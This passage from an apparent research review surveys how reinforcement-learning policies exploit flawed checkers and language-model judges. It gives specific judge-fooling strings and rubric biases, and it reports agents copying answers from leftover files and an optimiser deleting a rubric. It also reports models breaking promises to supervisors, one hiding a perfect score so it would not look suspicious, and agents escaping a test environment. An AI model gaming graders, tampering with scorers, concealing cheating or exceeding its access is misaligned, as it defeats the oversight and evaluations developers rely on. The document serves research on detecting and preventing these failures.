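| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a *delay*, true reward rises more slowly than normal but reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises but stops well below the normal level, and in a *collapse*, it falls. The label "delay" understates the harm to OLMo when half its right answers were rejected, since that run ended 13.5 points below normal.

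Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected a particular layout, the policy stopped using it and then received accurate rewards. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every right answer written in English, as nearly all of them were at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. The policy cannot avoid the errors if the checker rejects every answer on some subject, and Egashira and colleagues note that training on that subject then achieves nothing.

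Systematic false positives were worse because the policy learned to cause them. When the checker accepted answers with small errors, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Then almost every answer in a group scored 1, the advantages were zero, and learning stopped. Accuracy did not fall, because a policy that learns to give approximately correct answers can still find exact ones.

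Egashira and colleagues halved the range of errors that the checker accepted, so that it passed near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes than the original, yet the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Accepting near misses on both sides probably still trains the policy toward the correct number, while accepting them on only one side shifts its answers away.

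### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

In both cases the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, but the two words had different effects on the rest of the response. A policy that opened with "Certainly" then worked through the sum as before and mostly got it right. A policy rewarded for "python" began writing Python-like code followed by a block of supposed output. It could not run the code, so it made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave about −33.05.

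Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a pattern's *conditional advantage*. They calculate each answer's advantage using the true reward, then average it over the answers that contain the pattern. Suppose four of eight answers are right, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If "Certainly" appears in two right answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. If "python" appears in three wrong answers and no right ones, its conditional advantage is −1.

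They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers. Four of the runs show how starting frequency and conditional advantage combine.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
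| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Plateau |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Collapse |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Plateau |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Close to normal |

A phrase that tends to appear in good answers spreads even if it is fairly rare at first, because training also reinforces right answers, which are more likely to contain it. Learning then stalls once every answer contains the phrase. A common phrase that tends to appear in bad answers can take over before the policy has learned the task. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering it. A rarer phrase of this kind tends to disappear, because the right answers that training reinforces mostly lack it.

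These collapses also show a limit of J. A checker that accepts everything containing "python" never rejects a right answer, so its J equals 1 − FPR and cannot fall below zero. The theory of random errors would therefore never predict a collapse with such a checker. It averages over all wrong answers, but the policy can shift from those the checker rejects to those it accepts.

The same patterns appeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and, in a shorter test, with a 32-billion-parameter model. The choice of starting model mattered more. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so the flaw had no effect on it. But it did worse than the others with the checker that accepted near misses, and collapsed at all but the smallest tolerance.

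### Systematic errors that training tolerates

Some systematic false positives are hard for a policy to exploit. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain length range, most runs showed only a delay, and the false-positive rate stayed below 30%. Wider ranges were easier to hit and caused something closer to a plateau.

A judge's error is also less dangerous when the judge makes it inconsistently. When the judge wrongly accepted "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the loophole and learned almost normally. As a policy improves, its genuine attempts earn a reward more than half the time, so a trick that works half the time scores below average.

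Other errors are consistent but too specific for training to exploit much. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming exercises whose original tests, about three per exercise, always passed some wrong programs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these exercises, once with the original tests and once with about a hundred extra tests per exercise. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and Zhang classed nearly half of the 2,821 rewarded false positives as genuinely wrong code. Even so, the two trained models ended only 0.2 points apart on held-out exercises, and the share of false positives did not grow during training.

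The untrained model was already writing the same wrong programs, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one exercise gets no reward on the next, whereas "Certainly" can raise the score on any prompt. Zhang's main runs lasted only 400 steps, but a continuation to 800 steps also found no growth in these wrong programs. The result may not carry over to language-model judges, because persuasive wording can sway them but doesn't help a program pass fixed tests.

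### Exposure

A flaw in the judge can't affect training until the policy writes something that triggers it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes this point about wrong reference answers, which influence training only if the policy can produce an answer that matches them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use the same idea to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They calculate each pattern's *exposure* before training:

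exposure = answers per training step × share that follow the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

This is the number of rewards per step that the pattern would earn from the starting policy.

Lyu and colleagues chose 14 patterns that contain no mathematics but are known to fool judges, including a lone opening brace, fake system notices and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern as the solution to 471 problems. All the judges compared answers with a reference. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 256 of its answers in each training step.

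Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the unmodified policy matched any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. Before the reinforcement learning, they took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with answers matching each pattern, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so that the same pattern was rare in one and common in another.

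In six additional runs they planted only two patterns each. The table shows two of these runs, both with the same judge.

| Run and pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: claim that an advanced algorithm found the answer correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
| Run A: claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | Not exploited |
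| Run B: claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
| Run B: fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | Not exploited |

For the first row, the calculation is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewards per step. In run A, the judge accepts the claim about theorems more often, but the policy writes it too rarely. In run B, the policy writes the fake system notice more often, but the judge accepts it too rarely. In each run, one of the two factors alone would predict the wrong pattern, but their product predicts the right one.

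The main experiment had 36 runs: 24 used four judges with both easy and hard prompts, nine used three further judges with hard prompts, and three were controls with nothing planted. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that type, accepted by the judge, rose by at least five percentage points in two successive checks, which happened in 12 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in 2. The pattern with the highest exposure was also exploited first in all six of the runs with two planted patterns.

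Four more runs repeated earlier ones but added a rule that rejected one of the patterns. Predictions made beforehand from exposure were right in three of the four runs, while predictions from the false-positive rate were right in none. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited in the earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited a different pattern.

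Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, the number of steps before exploitation was about 280 divided by exposure, which suggests that a pattern must be rewarded a few hundred times before training exploits it. For the first row of the table, this predicts exploitation at about step 82, with a range from 44 to 153. In all six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate.

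The false-positive rate alone predicts whether the policy will exploit a pattern nearly as well as exposure does. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern chosen at random, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94% of the time. Exposure has a clearer advantage in predicting which of several serious flaws the policy will exploit first.

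### Hard prompts and later takeovers

The policy learned to exploit the judges' errors only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often on both, so the difference comes from how GRPO compares answers.

On hard prompts, the most vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers early in training, so an accepted trick stood out, with an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy prompts they accepted 61% to 67% of answers, and an accepted trick had an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8.

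Rejections matter too, because a pattern's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. A trick that works 61% of the time is well above average when the judge accepts 20% of answers, but slightly below average when it accepts 64%. One fake system notice failed to spread even on hard prompts because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, only slightly more than the 26% acceptance rate for all answers. Lyu and colleagues found that a score based on this difference separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did. The hard and easy prompts came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect.

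The average that a trick has to beat changes as the policy changes. In six runs, the policy later adopted a second pattern that the judge accepted more often than the first. For example, by step 40 one policy had begun answering with a lone opening brace, which the judge had accepted on 69% of problems in the earlier audit. Once most answers in a group were braces, other patterns could gain only if the judge accepted them more often than the brace. By step 170 the policy had switched to "Thought process:", which the judge had accepted on 86% of problems. Exposure at the start is therefore a guide to the first exploit, while the false-positive rate is a better guide to later ones, provided the policy still writes them occasionally.

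Exposure can also mislead when a pattern appears inside a genuine attempt at the task. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of OLMo's answers and guaranteed acceptance in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues. With 256 answers per step, its exposure was about 15, well above 1.92, the lowest exposure of any pattern exploited in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. Yet the phrase died out. Unlike a lone brace, which replaces the whole answer, a phrase in the middle of a calculation becomes more or less common along with the kind of calculation around it. For such phrases, developers would also need to know the conditional advantage.

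### Why accuracy on a fixed test set predicts so little

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, this accuracy was a misleading guide to which judges would be exploited. Six of the judges scored between 93% and 99% on the policy's ordinary answers. On hard prompts, all three versions of the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy, while only one version exploited the model that judge was built from, which scored 93.3%. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as the answer to 63% of problems, and the less accurate one did so for 13%.

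The accuracy test did not detect this because ordinary answers almost never consist of a lone brace. An average over the test set also does not show which features the errors depend on, or whether a policy could learn to produce those features. How often the errors occur depends on the policy as well as the judge, so no single error rate for the judge can be right for every policy.

Accuracy can still rule out very poor judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. For comparing good judges, Lyu and colleagues' results suggest testing them directly on known tricks and sampling the policy to see how often it uses those tricks. They needed 4,000 samples for each policy and set of prompts, about 5% of the answers generated in one training run.

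It is uncertain how far this method extends. The exposure experiments used one small policy, 300 training steps and mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. In the three runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing. The results therefore show which flaw training exploits once a policy writes several of these patterns fairly often, but not how often policies develop such patterns unaided. Egashira and colleagues wrote their checker's flaws by hand and tested them on arithmetic. Both experiments and the theory of J assume a judge that either accepts or rejects an answer. A judge that scores answers against a rubric can add a few hundredths of a point for a confident tone, and neither J nor exposure as defined here measures such errors.

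## What have policies learned to do when a judge was their reward?

Researchers helped bring about most of the tricks described so far by writing flaws into a checker or planting phrases in a policy's training data, but policies also find tricks on their own. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one discovered when a training run went wrong. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving the problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept accepting.

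### Responses with no answer in them

To see whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues collected ten strings that answer nothing, including a blank space, a colon and the word "solution" in four languages. They submitted each string as the response to questions from five benchmarks and always showed the judge the correct answer. The table gives the rates at which judges wrongly accepted the strings on one benchmark of factual and commonsense questions.

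| Judge | Colon | "Thought process:" | Average of ten strings | Worst string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 67.0% | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 11.7% | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Omni-Judge (trained to check answers) | 31.8% | 54.1% | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier (trained to check answers) | 0.9% | 17.3% | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% | 10.4% | 28.9% |
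| GPT-o1 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude-4 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These rates help explain the collapse. On such questions, a policy that always wrote "Thought process:" would earn an average reward of 0.67 from Qwen2.5-72B. An honest policy scored by an accurate judge would have to answer more than 67% of the questions correctly to earn more.

Taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help, nor did asking the judge to reason before deciding, and both could make the problem worse. A vote removes random errors, so its failure suggests that the judges were repeating the same mistake. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more, possibly because the judges had been partly checking whether the reference answer suited the question and paying too little attention to the response.

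Zhao and colleagues also trained two judges of their own on 160,000 labelled examples, plus 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. These judges accepted the ten strings at most 0.2% of the time on the benchmark in the table, though the larger one still accepted a lone comma for 5.1% of questions on another benchmark. None of the ten strings was in the added examples, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But the added examples covered only one kind of trick, and a policy that can no longer use one trick may soon switch to another, as Lyu and colleagues found.

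The newest judges in the study, GPT-o1 and Claude-4, are now well behind the strongest models. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-o1 suggests that current frontier models would reject these strings almost every time, but the study didn't test them. An acceptance rate of 3% would be too low for an opener to spread, except on prompts that the policy almost never solves. This is less reassuring for developers who use smaller or older judges. In the 2026 audit by Lyu and colleagues, one judge still accepted "Thought process:" for most problems.

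### Biases added to a rubric judge

A policy that writes only a colon is easy to catch. Failures are less obvious when the judge uses a rubric, because a policy can add flattery or filler to an answer that still meets most of the criteria. Developers then can't tell how much of the rise in score comes from better answers.

Wang and colleagues, who model a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, built a training environment called CHERRL to separate these parts. Two judges read every answer, both running the model Qwen3.5-27B. The clean judge scores the answer against the rubric. The biased judge looks only for one feature, such as self-praise, and returns 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The policy trains on

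reward = clean score + 0.5 × biased judge's result

The software records the two scores separately, so it can calculate the average gap between reward and clean score, which nobody can do with an ordinary judge. The gap is always half the share of answers that contain the feature, so a gap of 0.3 means that 60% of the answers have it.

The team tested four biases, which favored particular words, good wishes to the reader, self-praise and a fixed layout. They used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen3-4B, on prompts from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which asks medical questions. Each of the eight runs had one bias.

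The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues date the onset to the first step where two measures each pass a threshold: the gap between reward and clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The choice made little difference for most runs, but the onset for the layout bias ranged from step 301 to step 443.

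| Prompts and favored feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical, particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, layout | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
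| Medical, layout | | Never | |
| Instructions, good wishes | | Never | |

The *odds ratio* measures whether a feature is more common in successful or unsuccessful answers before exploitation begins. Suppose 20% of successful answers contain self-praise, and 32% of unsuccessful ones do. The odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for successful answers and 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 for unsuccessful ones, so the ratio is about 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

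Features with higher ratios became dominant sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature which often accompanies good work spreads along with it, because training reinforces the whole answer. A feature that mostly accompanies bad work spreads only if it makes up for the lower clean scores of the answers that contain it. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with short phrases in arithmetic answers.

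The evidence for this explanation is weak. There are only six data points, and both of the late ones come from self-praise, so something else about self-praise could be responsible. The early features also had ratios close to 1, meaning they appeared about equally often in good and bad answers. There is clearer evidence that a feature associated with bad answers takes longer to spread. The team guesses that the other two runs showed no exploitation because good wishes are rare in replies to detailed instructions and the favored layout is rare in medical answers. Longer runs might still have found these features.

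The time to onset and the speed at which the feature then spread had different causes. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the layout bias, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. A larger bonus did not speed up this part of training, which fits the idea that the policy was limited by its ability to produce the layout. When asked for each feature before training, the policy produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

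The policy learned less in all six cases where it exploited a bias than it did when trained without one. Before training, it scored 42.8 on the medical benchmark and 31.7 on an instruction-following benchmark. Training without a bias raised these scores to 47.4 and 33.3. All three biased policies trained on instructions finished below their starting score, while only the self-praising policy did so on medical questions. On both sets of prompts, self-praise took the longest to appear and lowered scores the most, so an exploit that appears late isn't necessarily mild.

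The results looked different on Arena-Hard, a more general benchmark that uses a language model to compare pairs of answers. The policy that had learned self-praise on the instruction prompts scored 10.5, while the policy trained on the same prompts without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge is biased toward some of the same habits. If so, a developer who checked the training run with a second judge could have picked the worse policy.

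The experiment's bonus of 0.5 is large, since the team counts an answer as successful once its clean score passes 0.5. A real judge's bias toward confident prose probably adds much less, though the order of onset was still the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The "clean" judge is also a language model with biases. Those biases affect both scores, so CHERRL can't detect them.

### When software rewrites the instructions

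The case of the deleted rubric comes from Wahi's report on several months of running loops in which a language model optimiser revised the instructions of AI agents and judges. Deleting the rubric lowered the measured error, and only a human audit caught the deletion. The work covered commercial contracts, compliance rules and code quality.

Wahi sorts the failures into four classes, according to where the score went wrong. The abstract counts eleven failures, although the catalogue lists twelve.

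| Class | Where the problem was | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge's verdict | The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used. A human expert gave it 1. |
| Harness and metric failures | The software around the judge | An agent returned correct findings as a list, and the scoring program crashed because it expected another format. |
| Ground-truth errors | The reference labels | A data-processing bug marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. |
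| Reward hacking | The agent or the optimiser | Agents found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers from them. |

In the tax-clause error, an agent correctly reported that the clauses were missing. The judge followed its instructions and marked the report as a false alarm because it conflicted with a faulty label. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to prevent the false alarm. In a one-off evaluation, the agent would only have lost a point, but optimisation made it worse at its job. A more accurate judge would not have helped, because the error was in the label.

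Copying answers from old files inflated scores the most, and it didn't require any weakness in the judge. On a suite of 47 contract cases, agents with access to the files scored 100%, compared with 68.1% for the same agent in a clean environment without tools. The agents even passed a badly written case that required them to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which revealed the copying because nobody reading the contract honestly would flag it.

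One failure in Wahi's catalogue closely resembles what happens when a policy trains against a judge. A judge compared the agent's explanations with human reviewers' explanations and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser began wrapping every explanation in standard text full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. Nothing in the earlier revisions had directed the optimiser to the keywords.

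Wahi's report can show that such failures happen in real use, but not how often. It covers one team, two broad kinds of work and one family of models. Most test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The company's systems are private, so nobody else can reproduce the numbers. Human experts had scored only 15 of the 54 directories in the code-quality suite, and a model adjusted to agree with them had scored the rest. Wahi also recorded failures as they came up rather than searching for them systematically.

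Some of these failures seem more likely than others to occur elsewhere. The deleted rubric won because of how one program handled missing ratings, so it would not win in software that reports an error instead. The keyword exploit relied on the judge's preference for certain wording, a weakness that CHERRL and many other studies also find. The loops also went wrong after few attempts. They ran for only about fifty rounds across ten suites, whereas reinforcement learning often runs for hundreds of steps.

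### Does training change what a model aims at?

A policy can learn every trick described so far without any internal representation of a judge. A more worrying possibility is that training teaches a model to work out what the scorer rewards, whatever that is, and produce it. Such a model would do the same on new tasks with new scorers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model or a set of tests during training, the scorer in an evaluation, or a monitor for a deployed model.

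A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that learns to mark difficult software tests as "skip" without any reasoning about rewards is reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behavior. This makes it hard to detect, because it acts just like a model that aims to do what its developers intend. The two models behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

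Just telling a model that two parties disagree doesn't work well. Some models recognized the conflict as a test and picked the answer they thought the testers wanted. One said it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it looked loyal to users when its stated reason was the reward.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They generated documents in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as though some invented fact were true. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The team trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and calculated

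grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the leadership prefers them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that follows the leadership's preference has a negative gap. Comparing two copies rules out some other explanations. A model that tends to use comprehensions anyway, or was merely trained on a lot of text about them, will use them about equally in both copies, so its gap will be about zero.

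The team mainly studied o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used several versions saved during capabilities training, before any safety training, and measured three features of coding style on 14 evaluations. On average, the gap between the grader and competing authorities grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others.

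They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but the work then turns out to require it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
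|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, and nearly all of the effect came from documents about one that rewards honesty. The model may have assumed from its earlier training that finishing was what counted. Encouragingly, the late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. The effect also appeared in a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

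Two checks support the method. The team trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy's gaps favored the authority it had learned to please. The team also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The average gap was 86 points for the gpt-oss-120b version, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for the Kimi K2.5 version, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to hack rewards only weakly.

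These results don't show that language-model judges cause reward-seeking, because the o3 experiment had no comparison run that trained the same model with a better or worse grader, or with tests instead of a judge. Even a perfect grader might produce a reward-seeking model, since paying attention to the grader would still earn high rewards. The results also come from versions of o3 without safety training, not the version OpenAI released. The method can detect only sensitivity to the grader, so it can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being changed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other motives that are easy to confuse with reward-seeking, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward. Models with these different motives could behave alike in training and differently afterwards.

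Other companies' models also show signs of attention to graders, though less direct ones. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task. Unlike Wahi's agents, whose perfect score gave them away, this model deliberately submitted a worse solution, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

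### How often current models cheat

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched a public record of how AI models behave. Its test of reward hacking covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. A model cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

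The rates below for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The other rates are also Gray Swan results, reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
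| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates vary enormously, and the low ones show that a frontier model need not cheat often. But the rates are weak evidence about judges. Gray Swan tests finished models that have each been through many kinds of training, so a high rate doesn't show that a judge taught the model to cheat. Serious incidents are also possible when the rate is low. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

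The rates also depend heavily on the test. Gray Swan reports the same 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another benchmark, on which Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. Its tasks are designed to tempt a model into cheating, which probably explains some of the difference.

Part of Fable 5.2's good behavior may depend on signs that it is being tested. In one of the tempting tasks, it cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, any test that Fable 5.2 can recognize will underestimate how often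 it cheats in ordinary use.

Cheating can also be hard to recognize. When the benchmark's graders marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first thought the graders had a bug and nearly overruled them, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the graders were right. The numbers in the model's account differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

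## Does a stronger judge or a better rubric remove the problem?

Many of the judges that policies exploited were small or old, so an obvious remedy is a better judge. In Haosen Wang's runs on school mathematics, the same small policy trained against judges of several sizes and families, so the judges can be compared directly. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted. An answer counts as accepted if it passed a threshold that 80% of right answers passed at the start. Before training, the policy answered 33% of problems correctly.

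| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Late in training | Policy's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges did less harm. But the largest still ended up accepting nearly half of all wrong answers, and judges of about the same size from other families did much worse. The mistakes that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted were often subtle. In one answer, every step was right until the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

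Exploitation may depend on how good the judge is in absolute terms. Some researchers instead expect it to depend on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. Wang compared a judge about six times the size of its policy with another about five times the size of its own. If relative strength were what mattered, the first policy should have taken at least as long to exploit its judge as the second, but it did so 3.5 times sooner. The second judge was better in absolute terms. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations.

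### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger test on open-ended questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

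Because the answers and rubrics were identical, any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's had to come from the judges. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

wrong-credit rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 26 of those points, the rate is 65%. The table's error columns show shares of all criteria, measured on the policy's answers before training.

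| Training judge and domain | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Wrong-credit rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the training score stayed close to the panel's score. With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score on medical prompts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then flattened. The weaker judge's wrong-credit rate also rose by about 25 points when the policies were larger, at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

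Part of that climb may come from slower progress. Once a policy stops improving, verdicts that flip on borderline criteria make up a larger share of the new credits. But the policy trained with the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed near there. Each configuration ran only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

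Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly given credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. For example, a judge might credit "names the side effects and says which need urgent care" when the answer only names them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge of this kind therefore makes the same types of mistake less often, but a policy can still learn to exploit those that remain.

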